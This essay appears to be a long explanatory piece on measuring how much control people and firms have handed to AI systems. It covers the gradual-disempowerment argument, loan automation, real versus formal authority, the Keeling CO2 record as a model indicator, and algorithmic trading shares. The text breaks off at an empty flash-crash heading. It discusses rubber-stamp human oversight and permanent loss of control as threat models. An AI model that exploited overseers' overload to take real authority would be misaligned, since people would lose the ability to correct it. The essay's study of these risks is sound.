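# Measuring how much control people have delegated to AI systems

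## What a measure of delegated control would have to capture

Delegating to an AI system means letting it do or decide something that a person would otherwise have done or decided. A traveller lets an assistant choose and pay for a flight, a bank lets software accept or refuse borrowers, and a programmer leaves an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments) to work through the night. Each of them hands over a little control, usually for a good reason. Climate policy can use the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as a total, but there is no similar measure of how much control the people and firms in a whole society have handed over.

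The worry behind the question is older than today's AI agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described dangers in which many actors each have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilisation. As an example, he imagined a much worse version of global warming, in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Every driver has a reason to keep driving, even though no single driver causes the warming. Bostrom guessed that a private gain worth less than 1 percent of a person's income might tempt half the world's population to act this way.

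One could dispute that delegation belongs in that class, since most handovers of work harm nobody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handovers could still be dangerous in total. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI slightly weakens that dependence, and so does a ministry that lets AI draft its rules. Both are following ordinary incentives, and nobody has to plan the result. If this is right, the total amount of delegation matters more than any single handover.

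### One loan, four quantities

Much of the data on AI and work measures something close to delegation rather than delegation itself. Bank loan approval illustrates the differences.

Exposure is how much AI could speed up or otherwise affect a task. In a widely used definition from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task is exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, at equal quality. A loan officer's task is exposed if she can read an AI summary of an applicant's accounts in two minutes instead of spending ten on the accounts themselves, even though she still makes the decision.

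Delegability is how much of a task an AI agent could take over, whether or not anyone has let it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, the United States' database of occupations. The scale has four levels:

- no meaningful role for the agent;
- augmentation, where a person does the task with AI help at each step;
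- partial delegation, where the agent completes substantial steps alone but a person still does an essential step or reviews the work;
- full delegation, where a person only sets the task and accepts the result.

The raters also recorded obstacles to delegation: a need for physical presence, a legal requirement that a human sign, a need for in-person trust, or lack of access to systems and data. A small consumer loan with digital records might be rated fully delegable, and a loan that a named officer must sign partly delegable. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 percent of task time was rated at least partly delegable and 2.5 percent fully delegable.

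Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño distinguish delegation from exposure by "a change of owner". A model can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. Conversely, a chat-only model saved little time in reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, while an agent with access to both can do the whole job. In practice, though, occupations that score high on delegability also tend to score high on exposure. The delegability scores correlate at 0.93 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and neither set measures what people have handed over. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat their index as an upper bound on delegation, but that holds only if people never give agents work that the agents do badly, which seems optimistic.

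Adoption is how much people use AI, regardless of how much authority the AI has. If nine in ten loan officers use an AI tool every day, adoption at the bank is high whether the tool checks spelling or decides who gets a loan.

Delegation in lending can be measured only when someone records whether a person or a system decided each loan application. The American lending company Upstart reports that more than 90 percent of its loans go through with no human intervention on its part. The figure was 91 percent for the third quarter of 2025, according to the PYMNTS article *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. This is a delegation share, the fraction of a defined set of decisions or actions that a system makes or carries out. It is calculated from loans made, so it excludes refused applications. It also covers only intervention by Upstart, so staff at the more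 than 100 banks and credit unions that use its models may still play a part.

Researchers also disagree about how much a person must hand over before it counts as delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation in everyday agent use as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add responsibility and accountability for the outcome. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, instead define delegation as adopting an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They concede that most existing studies cover willingness, adoption or self-reported use rather than observed reliance. The choice of definition can change whether a case counts as delegation. If a loan officer approves every AI recommendation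 without reading the file, she has kept the authority to execute, but by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's standard she has delegated nearly everything.

### Who signs and who decides

Economists met the same problem in human organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects. The principal learns which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one does best to approve the proposal, as long as their interests are not too far apart, because a blind choice of her own could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability

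(1 − *E*) × *e*

even though the principal could overrule him every time.

An AI system could take the subordinate's place, though the 1997 paper does not consider this case. If the AI has an informed recommendation for every file (*e* = 1), a loan officer with time to investigate one file in ten holds real authority over about a tenth of the loans she signs. This can happen even if she works hard. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

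The model also gives a reason to distrust the override rate, the fraction of a system's outputs that the responsible person changes or rejects. An officer overrides a recommendation only if she investigates the file and disagrees with the system. If she investigates 80 percent of files and disagrees on 1.25 percent of those, she overrides 1 percent of recommendations. A hurried colleague who investigates 2 percent of files and disagrees on half of those also overrides 1 percent, even though the first officer controls 80 percent of her decisions and the colleague controls only 2 percent.

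This gap has come up in European law, in a case about loans. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores that banks used to decide whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. A survey of formal authority would have attributed all of those refusals to the banks.

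Delegation is the extent to which a system acts without a person choosing, checking or approving what it does. There are several degrees of it between a person doing everything and a person doing nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts them by the role left to the user. The loan cases in the table are illustrations.

| User's role | Division of work | A loan application |
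|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and acts; the agent helps on request | The officer works the file and asks for a summary of the accounts |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent checks income while the officer assesses the business plan |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | The agent works the file and asks how to treat irregular earnings |
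| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent prepares the decision and the officer confirms it |
| Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has activity logs and an off-switch | The agent lends or refuses and the officer can read the log |

The essay follows one request for a research report through all five roles, using the same model and tools each time. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and a test of what an agent can do will not show which role its users play. The approver and observer roles are the hardest to keep distinct. The essay notes that an agent that can earn money after a user gives a simple approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes a "veneer of human oversight"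 where a person's job is to approve a predetermined decision.

### Proposed metrics and an objection

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political metrics. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by humans rather than AI, and how common and deep human-AI relationships are. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security forces; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They would also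 track how change in one domain affects another, for instance through AI involvement in lobbying.

These proposals come without data. Only the corporate decisions and the unsupervised spending are close to delegation shares, and both need definitions that the paper does not supply. For example, it does not specify which corporate decisions are major or how an outsider would establish that AI had primarily made one. A board that votes on a plan written by AI has kept its formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

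The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many people would call it a gain. Adoption figures do not separate the uses that strengthen people from the uses that weaken them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, likewise holds that deference to AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment or a problem. Aghion and Tirole's principal also gains something from losing control, because a subordinate with real authority shows more initiative.

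The post's remedy is to add other evidence to the usage figures. Researchers could interview people in a given sector, ask whether they feel less powerful, or test whether they can still predict what a system will do. They could also run a seeded-error test, which slips known errors into a human overseer's workload and counts how many the overseer catches. This test bears directly on real authority because it can distinguish the careful loan officer from the hurried one. A commenter on the post warned that such tests are biased towards failures that are expected and easy to stage. They also miss institutional causes, such as an overseer who spots a problem but fears liability for acting on it.

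The objection shows that loss of control can't be inferred directly from adoption, but it does less damage to the case for counting delegation. Interviews can show whether a person is better off for her own use of AI. Everyone interviewed could be better off while the combined effect that Kulveit and colleagues describe kept growing, so both interviews and counts of delegation are necessary.

A measure would also have to capture whether people can take back the control they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment, in which people could keep formal authority but lose effective influence. The disempowerment is permanent only if they have also lost, for good, any realistic means of restoring that influence. A bank that automates 90 percent of its lending but keeps officers able to resume the work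 is in a different position from a bank that automates the same share and has no such officers.

A useful measure would count decisions or actions, rather than users or tasks that AI might affect. It would record the role left to a person in each one and test a sample of the human approvals. It would also weight each decision or action by its stakes, because a plain count gives a drafted email the same weight as an executed trade, which is harder to undo.

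Few existing figures come close to measuring delegated control, so it helps to check each on the same five points: what it counts, out of what total, who counts it, how often, and whether it reflects real authority. Upstart counts the loans completed without intervention by its staff, out of all the loans it enabled, and publishes the figure with its quarterly results. The figure reflects real authority inside Upstart, but not necessarily at the banks that use its models.

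## Atmospheric carbon dioxide as the model of a global indicator

Upstart's figure covers only its own loans, and the company calculates it. By contrast, two institutions separately measure atmospheric carbon dioxide with instruments on one volcano in Hawaii, and their measurements track what power stations, cars and deforestation have added to the air worldwide. Producing this record took years of careful calibration.

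### The Keeling record

In the early twentieth century, scientists suspected that burning fossil fuels might be raising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but their few measurements varied widely, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve*. In the 1950s Charles David Keeling, a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology, began taking measurements with a more precise instrument. His readings in the city of Pasadena also varied widely. In remote places (the coast at Big Sur, rainforest in Washington State, mountain forest in Arizona), they were high at night, when plants and soils give off carbon dioxide into still air near the ground. Every afternoon they settled at about 310 parts per million (ppm), after turbulence had mixed the local air with air from much further away.

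Keeling proposed continuous measurements at remote stations, including the South Pole and the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. Roger Revelle of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Keeling took a job, preferred large surveys every decade or so. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* argues that such surveys would have left room for doubt, because a rise between a few scattered measurements could be a random fluctuation or the result of a change in method.

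The Mauna Loa analyser started in March 1958 and recorded 313 ppm on its first day. The level climbed until May, fell until October, then climbed again, as plants in the northern hemisphere took up carbon dioxide in summer and returned it in winter. The second year's average was higher than the first. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reported a rise of about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, where the record was longest. Fossil fuels would have added 1.4 ppm a year if all their carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. The small difference could mean that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing, but Keeling thought it just as reasonable that something else was offsetting their uptake. The seasonal swing in the north was several times larger than the yearly rise, so a small change in whatever drove it could have been enough. Later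 data support his caution, since land and ocean together absorb about half of what people emit.

The rise has since become faster. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives an average of 432.00 ppm for May 2026, the seasonal high point. After the usual seasonal decline, the October average was 426.69 ppm, 1.82 ppm above October 2025, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026). ECOticias' *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026), citing official data, gives a daily average of 429.2 ppm for 19 November 2026. Over the latest three years the level rose by an average of 2.79 ppm a year, the fastest three-year rate in the series.

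### How the instrument works and how scientists check it

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began its own measurements at Mauna Loa in 1974. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008, since updated) explains the method. NOAA measures the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air. This share changes only when carbon dioxide enters or leaves the air, whereas a count per cubic metre would also change whenever the air expanded or water evaporated into it.

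Air flows in from the top of a 38-metre tower, and a cold trap freezes out the water vapour. The air then enters a chamber where a laser beam bounces between highly reflective mirrors. When the laser switches off, the trapped light leaks away, and it fades faster if the air absorbs some of it. The analyser compares the fading time at a wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs with the time at one it does not, and calculates the amount of carbon dioxide from the difference. NOAA has used this technique since April 2019. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa*, an earlier guide by Tans and Thoning, describes the older analysers, which shone infrared light through a cell of air and measured how much came out at the other end.

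Most of the work goes into calibration. Once an hour the analyser measures a reference gas, so that any drift in the instrument cancels out. About every two weeks staff run five cylinders of known concentration through it and fit a curve that converts its output into ppm. Those cylinders trace back to 15 primary standards, which NOAA keeps for the World Meteorological Organization. Laboratory staff measure the primary standards directly about every year and a half by freezing the carbon dioxide out of a known volume of air and calculating its amount from pressure, volume and temperature.

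Another check resembles the seeded-error test for human overseers. Every 11 hours the system measures a cylinder whose carbon dioxide content the staff know accurately but the analyser treats as unknown. A wrong reading reveals a fault in the calibration.

NOAA leaves many of the observatory's hourly readings out of its average, though it keeps the data. It excludes hours when daytime wind brings air up the slope from vegetation lower on the island, and hours when the readings fluctuate too much for well-mixed air. In 2014, only 37.9 percent of hours counted towards the average. People chose these rules, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they shape the result.

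Scripps and NOAA use different analysers, calibration scales and rules for choosing which hours of data to use, but they get nearly the same numbers. From 1974 to 2019 their monthly averages differed by 0.07 ppm on average. The gap was wider in May 2026, when NOAA reported 432.3 ppm and Scripps 432.00 ppm, but both found a rise of 1.8 ppm over the year. Spain has run a separate series at Izaña, on Tenerife, since 1984. AEMET's *Record atmospheric CO₂ concentration at the Izaña Observatory in 2026* (2026) reports a record there too.

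### From tonnes emitted to parts per million

Measurements from Mauna Loa alone can approximate the global concentration of carbon dioxide because winds mix the gas through a hemisphere within months and between the hemispheres in about a year, while much of it stays in the air for centuries. Mauna Loa and the South Pole are some 12,000 kilometres apart, yet all the monthly averages that Keeling published for the two places lie between 310 and 316 ppm. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) cautions that the Mauna Loa value may differ from the global average at the surface, which NOAA calculates from remote sites at sea level. A tonne emitted by a cement works in India still warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted by a car in Texas, because both mix into the same atmosphere.

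The concentration is also a stock, the amount accumulated at a given moment. Emissions and removals are flows, the amounts that enter or leave over a period. The stock already reflects past emissions and removals, so scientists can measure it without adding up two centuries of coal records.

Converting tonnes into ppm takes one constant. Dry air weighs about 5.13 million gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) in total. A carbon dioxide molecule is heavier than an average air molecule by a factor of 44.01 / 28.97, so one molecule in every million corresponds to

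5.13 million Gt × (1 / 1,000,000) × (44.01 / 28.97) ≈ 7.8 Gt of carbon dioxide.

The change over a year is then

change in ppm = (emissions − uptake by land − uptake by ocean) / 7.8

with all three flows in Gt. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts total emissions in 2025, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, at 42.8 Gt. If all of that had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen by 5.5 ppm. At Mauna Loa it rose by 2.23 ppm, or about 17 Gt. Land and ocean therefore absorbed roughly 25 Gt, nearly 60 percent of the year's emissions.

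The sinks absorbed more than usual that year. Over the long run, according to the Scripps CO2 Program, the curve fits a rule that 57 percent of fossil-fuel emissions stay in the atmosphere. The rule leaves out emissions from land use; if they are included, the share at today's proportions is about half. For 2026 the Global Carbon Project expects 38.2 Gt from fossil sources, and 57 percent of that would raise the concentration by 2.79 ppm. This matches the latest three-year average to the second decimal, which must be partly luck, but the rule was fitted to much older data and has held up well.

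The rise in CO₂ in a single year does not closely track emissions. EcoPortal lists annual rises of 1.84 ppm in 2022, 3.32 in 2023, 3.33 in 2024 and 2.23 in 2025, although fossil emissions changed by only a few percent over those years. Most of the variation comes from the sinks, which absorb more CO₂ in some years than in others. The Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026) forecasts an unusually large rise in 2027 because El Niño, a warm phase in the Pacific, weakens the sinks.

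The concentration is therefore a poor guide to what people did this year. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026. That is about 0.15 Gt, or 0.02 ppm, which is a tenth of the 0.2 ppm accuracy that Tans and Thoning give for the measurements. Researchers have to count fuel to detect a change that small, so even this well-known stock measure needs separate measures of the flows.

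### From concentration to warming

Carbon dioxide matters for climate because it absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate to space. Scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. A widely used approximation, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C is the concentration, C₀ is the starting concentration and ln is the natural logarithm. The relationship is logarithmic because carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the centre of its main absorption band. Extra gas works mostly at the edges of the band, so each added ppm does a little less than the one before.

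Doubling the concentration from any starting level gives 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.71 watts per square metre. The Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* gives a preindustrial level of about 278 ppm and a global average of 425.6 ppm for 2025. The table applies both formulas to these levels and to two successive doublings.

| Concentration | Extra carbon dioxide in the air since preindustrial times | Forcing since preindustrial times |
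|---|---|---|
| 278 ppm (preindustrial) | 0 | 0 |
| 425.6 ppm (2025) | about 1,150 Gt | 2.28 W/m² |
| 556 ppm (one doubling) | about 2,170 Gt | 3.71 W/m² |
| 1,112 ppm (two doublings) | about 6,510 Gt | 7.42 W/m² |

By 2025 the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen 53 percent of the way to its first doubling, and the forcing had risen 61 percent of the way to the level it would reach at that doubling. Completing the doubling would require about 1,020 Gt more carbon dioxide in the air. If half of all emissions stay there, people would have to emit about 2,040 Gt, which is 47 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. A second doubling would add the same forcing as the first but require twice as much additional gas.

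The amount of warming is much less certain than the forcing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimated in 2021 that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees. Neither the direction of the change nor its mechanism is in doubt.

### Methane and the choice of a common unit

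Carbon dioxide is one of several greenhouse gases. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update by climate scientists, puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

To add methane to carbon dioxide in this way, someone has to decide how many tonnes of carbon dioxide count as equal to one tonne of methane.

The usual weight is the global warming potential. Scientists add up the forcing that a tonne of each gas causes over a chosen number of years, then divide the total for methane by the total for carbon dioxide. Methane is a far stronger absorber, but most of it breaks down within a decade or two, so its global warming potential is lower over longer periods. The IPCC's 2021 figures for methane from fossil sources are 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100 years.

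The choice of time horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can afford to stop either 1 million tonnes of methane leaks or 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Over 20 years, the methane is equivalent to 82.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it is the better target. Over 100 years, it is equivalent to 29.8 million tonnes, so the carbon dioxide is the better target. Although the physics of both gases is well understood, no further measurement would settle which horizon is right, because that depends on how much one cares about warming soon compared with warming later. Climate reporting uses 100 years, which is a sensible convention.

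### What the concentration leaves out

The concentration of carbon dioxide does not show who emitted it, because the mixing that lets one station represent the world also removes evidence of where the gas came from. Isotopes give limited information about sources. Keeling used the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 to argue that the seasonal swing came from land plants. But isotopes cannot separate one country's coal from another's, so climate treaties rely on national emissions inventories.

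The forcing formula is smooth, so nothing in it marks 450 or 500 ppm as dangerous. Researchers have to study an ice sheet or a rainforest itself to find out whether it has a threshold. In laboratory games, uncertainty about such thresholds makes cooperation harder. The concentration alone also doesn't determine the amount of harm, because a heatwave of a given strength kills more people in a city without air conditioning than in one that has it.

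### Who pays for the record

Governments have paid for most of this work, sometimes reluctantly. Keeling's 1960 paper credits the National Science Foundation, the US Weather Bureau and the Office of Naval Research. According to the Scripps CO2 Program, budget cuts stopped its measurements for a time in 1964, and they would have ended then if Keeling had not fought for them. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials tried to transfer all such work to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme, which at one point had to promise two new discoveries a year. Keeling argued that the programme should continue in case NOAA's own ran into trouble.

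The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide measurements may now end. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits Medill News Service, reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate NOAA's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, which includes the laboratory that runs the measurements. This is the second such attempt in two years. Congress would have to approve the proposal, and the measurements were still running in November 2026.

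In November 2022, lava from Mauna Loa also interrupted the work by burying the access road. Both programmes moved to the neighbouring volcano Maunakea until they could resume at Mauna Loa in 2023. If Mauna Loa closed, other stations would still track the global level, but the longest direct record would have a gap.

### Properties to look for in other measures

Delegation does not mix as a gas does. A bank's lending records in one country reveal nothing about hospitals in another, so there is no equivalent of Mauna Loa, and any total would have to come from many separate counts. Five properties of the carbon dioxide record are worth looking for in those counts:

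- A common unit. A refused loan, a share trade and a drafted letter have no obvious equivalent of the tonne. Someone would have to choose weights for them, with less physics to go on than in the case of methane.
- Additivity. Two countries' tonnes add up without overlap. If one AI system scores a borrower and a second approves the loan on the strength of that score, a count of delegated decisions could come to one or two.
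- Accumulation. A delegation share is a flow, and it would fall at once if a firm took the work back. Lost skills and dismissed staff may build up behind it, but they need measures of their own.
- Independent measurement. Scripps and NOAA can each find the other's mistakes. An outsider who wants to check Upstart's share of automated loans needs Upstart's records.
- A known causal link to harm. A formula connects each added ppm to forcing. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect harm from accumulated delegation, but nobody can yet calculate how much harm a given increase would do, and some increases may do none.

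## The share of trading carried out by algorithms

Trading comes closer to having those properties than lending does, and it should be the part of the economy most likely to have a good measure of delegation. Every trade has a price and a quantity, so trades can be added up in money, and an exchange keeps a time-stamped record that neither the buyer nor the seller controls. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, can tell from such records whether a person or a program placed an order, and their data series begins in 2012.

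### The steps of a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to own more of a supermarket chain and buys 500,000 shares. That purchase involves several decisions, each made by a person or an algorithm.

| Step | What it settles | Who or what usually does it | Algorithmic trading under EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a portfolio | How much of each asset to hold | A manager; a published rule in an index fund; a statistical model in a quantitative fund | No, because it sets no detail of an order |
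| Deciding to buy | Whether to place an order, and how large | A person at most traditional funds; software at high-speed firms | Only if software makes the decision |
| Splitting the order | The size and timing of each piece | An execution algorithm | Yes |
| Routing | Which exchange or other venue gets each piece | Software | Not if the system does nothing else |
| Quoting prices | The prices at which a market maker will buy and sell | Software, on most electronic markets | Yes |

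A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. The pension fund probably buys many of its shares from market makers.

An execution algorithm may make thousands of choices during the fund's purchase, and a good one might save the fund a fraction of a percent. The decision to own the supermarket chain at all matters far more to the pensioners and the chain, though a manager may have made it in one meeting. Index funds are harder to classify because nobody at the fund decides whether to include the chain. The fund copies a list, but people at the index provider wrote the rule behind it, and anyone can read that rule.

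### What the law counts as algorithmic

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its wording after leaving the EU. *Algorithmic trading*, a glossary entry from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route, confirm or process orders without setting any parameter.

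The test of "limited or no human intervention" is easy to meet. Under the implementing rule, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces, an automated system need only make decisions at one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, considers that trading can be algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A fund manager could therefore choose the share, the amount and whether to buy or sell, submit the order herself, and still count as an algorithmic trader because software chose the timing.

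Finextra's *Don't be fooled by statistics*, an industry blog post, guesses that nearly all traders, possibly all, sometimes use at least a stop order, which triggers automatically at a set price, or an iceberg order, which shows the market only part of its size. If that is right, a share based on the legal definition would be close to 100 percent and give regulators almost no information.

High-frequency trading is a narrower category. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* defines it by equipment that minimises delay, such as a server housed next to the exchange's own, a system that handles individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages during the day. The United States has no equivalent definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The CFTC proposed rules for automated trading in 2015 but dropped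 them in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

Neither European definition depends on whether the algorithm learns. A program that sells 1,000 shares every five minutes counts as algorithmic trading, and so does a neural network that picks its own trades. Measuring how much trading machine-learning systems do therefore requires separate data, most of which comes from surveys of firms.

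The latest large survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the FCA. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that autonomous trading remains limited. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites the *Financial Times*, reports that some 80 percent of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The surveyed firms described themselves, and only about 100 completed the whole survey, so the 2 percent could represent as few as two firms.

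### Official estimates

The most careful official series covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) analysed transactions at CME, the largest US futures exchange. They divided volume into automated, manual and non-electronic trading, which covers pit trades and large blocks agreed privately between two parties. From November 2016 to October 2018, the automated share was 84.4 percent in currency futures, 73.7 percent in equities, 71.2 percent in interest rates, 67.6 percent in metals, 66.5 percent in energy and 55.5 percent in agriculture. Across all these groups, the automated share was 70.2 percent, up from 65.4 percent in the previous two years.

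A second CFTC staff study, published the same week, reported higher figures. It covered automatically placed orders in 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 (CFTC, 2019). Gizmodo reported that livestock was the only one of the study's eight markets in which automation was below 70 percent, whereas Haynes and Roberts found it below 70 percent in metals, energy and agriculture. The most likely reason for the difference is that Haynes and Roberts included hundreds of minor products, some of which, such as coal and electricity futures, traded almost entirely off the electronic platform.

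Official figures for other markets are older or narrower. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, wrote in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that estimates of high-frequency trading were typically half of all share volume or more. ESMA's *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) sampled 100 shares. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated the use of execution algorithms in spot currency trading, where currencies are exchanged almost immediately, in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020). For US government bonds, five US agencies used 2014 data in their *Joint Staff Report* on a day of extreme price swings to measure the share of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and mostly at high speed.

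| Market | Period | What the share measures | Out of what total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures (Haynes and Roberts) | 2016–18 | Automated orders | All contracts traded at CME | 70% |
| US shares (SEC) | about 2009 | High-frequency trading | Share volume | 50% or more |
| EU shares (ESMA) | May 2013 | High-frequency trading | Value traded in the sample | 24–43% |
| Spot currencies (BIS) | about 2020 | Execution algorithms | Global spot turnover | 10–20% |
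| Ten-year US Treasury notes (five agencies) | 2014 | Principal trading firms | Electronic trading between dealers | over 50% |

The BIS figure for currencies covers only the algorithms that customers use to carry out large orders. It excludes the software that banks and trading firms use to quote prices to those customers, so the table does not show that currency futures are several times as automated as currency trading itself.

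The totals also cover only part of the market. *FCA: Less than a third of UK share trading takes place on central order books* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of UK share trading by value in October 2026 went through the public order books where buyers' and sellers' orders meet. An algorithmic share calculated from those books alone would miss nearly three quarters of the market. According to Fi-Desk's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, CME could see most trading in both US government bonds and their futures by about 2020, but no regulator could.

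### One day's trading, counted four ways

Suppose four fund managers trade one company's shares at £10 each on the same day. The first decides to buy 100,000 shares and the second decides to sell 100,000, and each uses an execution algorithm that splits the order into 200 pieces. A market maker's algorithm buys every piece from the seller and sells every piece to the buyer. This makes 400 trades worth £2 million, and the market maker's algorithm also sends 20,000 quotes and cancellations. The other two managers agree by telephone to exchange 300,000 shares in one block worth £3 million, and each reports the deal with one message.

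| What one counts | Algorithms | Total | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20,400 | 20,402 | 99.99% |
| Trades | 400 | 401 | 99.8% |
| Value | £2 million | £5 million | 40% |
| Managers' decisions to own more or less | 0 | 4 | 0% |

All four rows are correct, and a newspaper could truthfully report any of them as the share of trading that algorithms do.

The ESMA study found a similar but less extreme pattern in real data. High-frequency trading made up 58–76 percent of orders, 30–49 percent of trades and 24–43 percent of value traded. The lower estimates count only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, and the upper ones count any firm that changes or cancels its orders very quickly. Counting orders also inflates the figures for some products more than others. On the SEC's *Research and Analysis* page, the ratio of volume traded to volume ordered is more than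 ten times higher for company shares than for exchange-traded products such as index funds.

The number of trades can rise without people making more trading decisions. *FTSE 350 Trade Count Rose 35%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the number of trades in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, rose by 35 percent in seven years, while their value stayed broadly flat after inflation. The average trade therefore shrank by about a quarter.

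Even the share of volume depends on the counting rule, because each trade has two sides. Suppose algorithms are on both sides of 50 percent of trades and on one side of another 40 percent. Their share is 70 percent if each side is counted separately, 90 percent if a trade counts when at least one side is automated, and 50 percent if both sides must be. Haynes and Roberts publish this breakdown by contract. They also show that automated traders often close a position within a minute of opening it, whereas people usually hold for much longer. A program that buys and resells the same contract a hundred times in a day adds a lot to volume even though it holds nothing when the day ends.

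Regulators in Europe could calculate a figure much closer to the last row of the table. According to Finextra, firms there must report which person or algorithm was responsible for the investment decision and which for the execution. The proportion of investment decisions that firms attribute to algorithms, weighted by value, would be a true delegation share. It would still depend on how honestly firms report cases in which a manager approves whatever her model outputs.

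### The flash crash of May 2010

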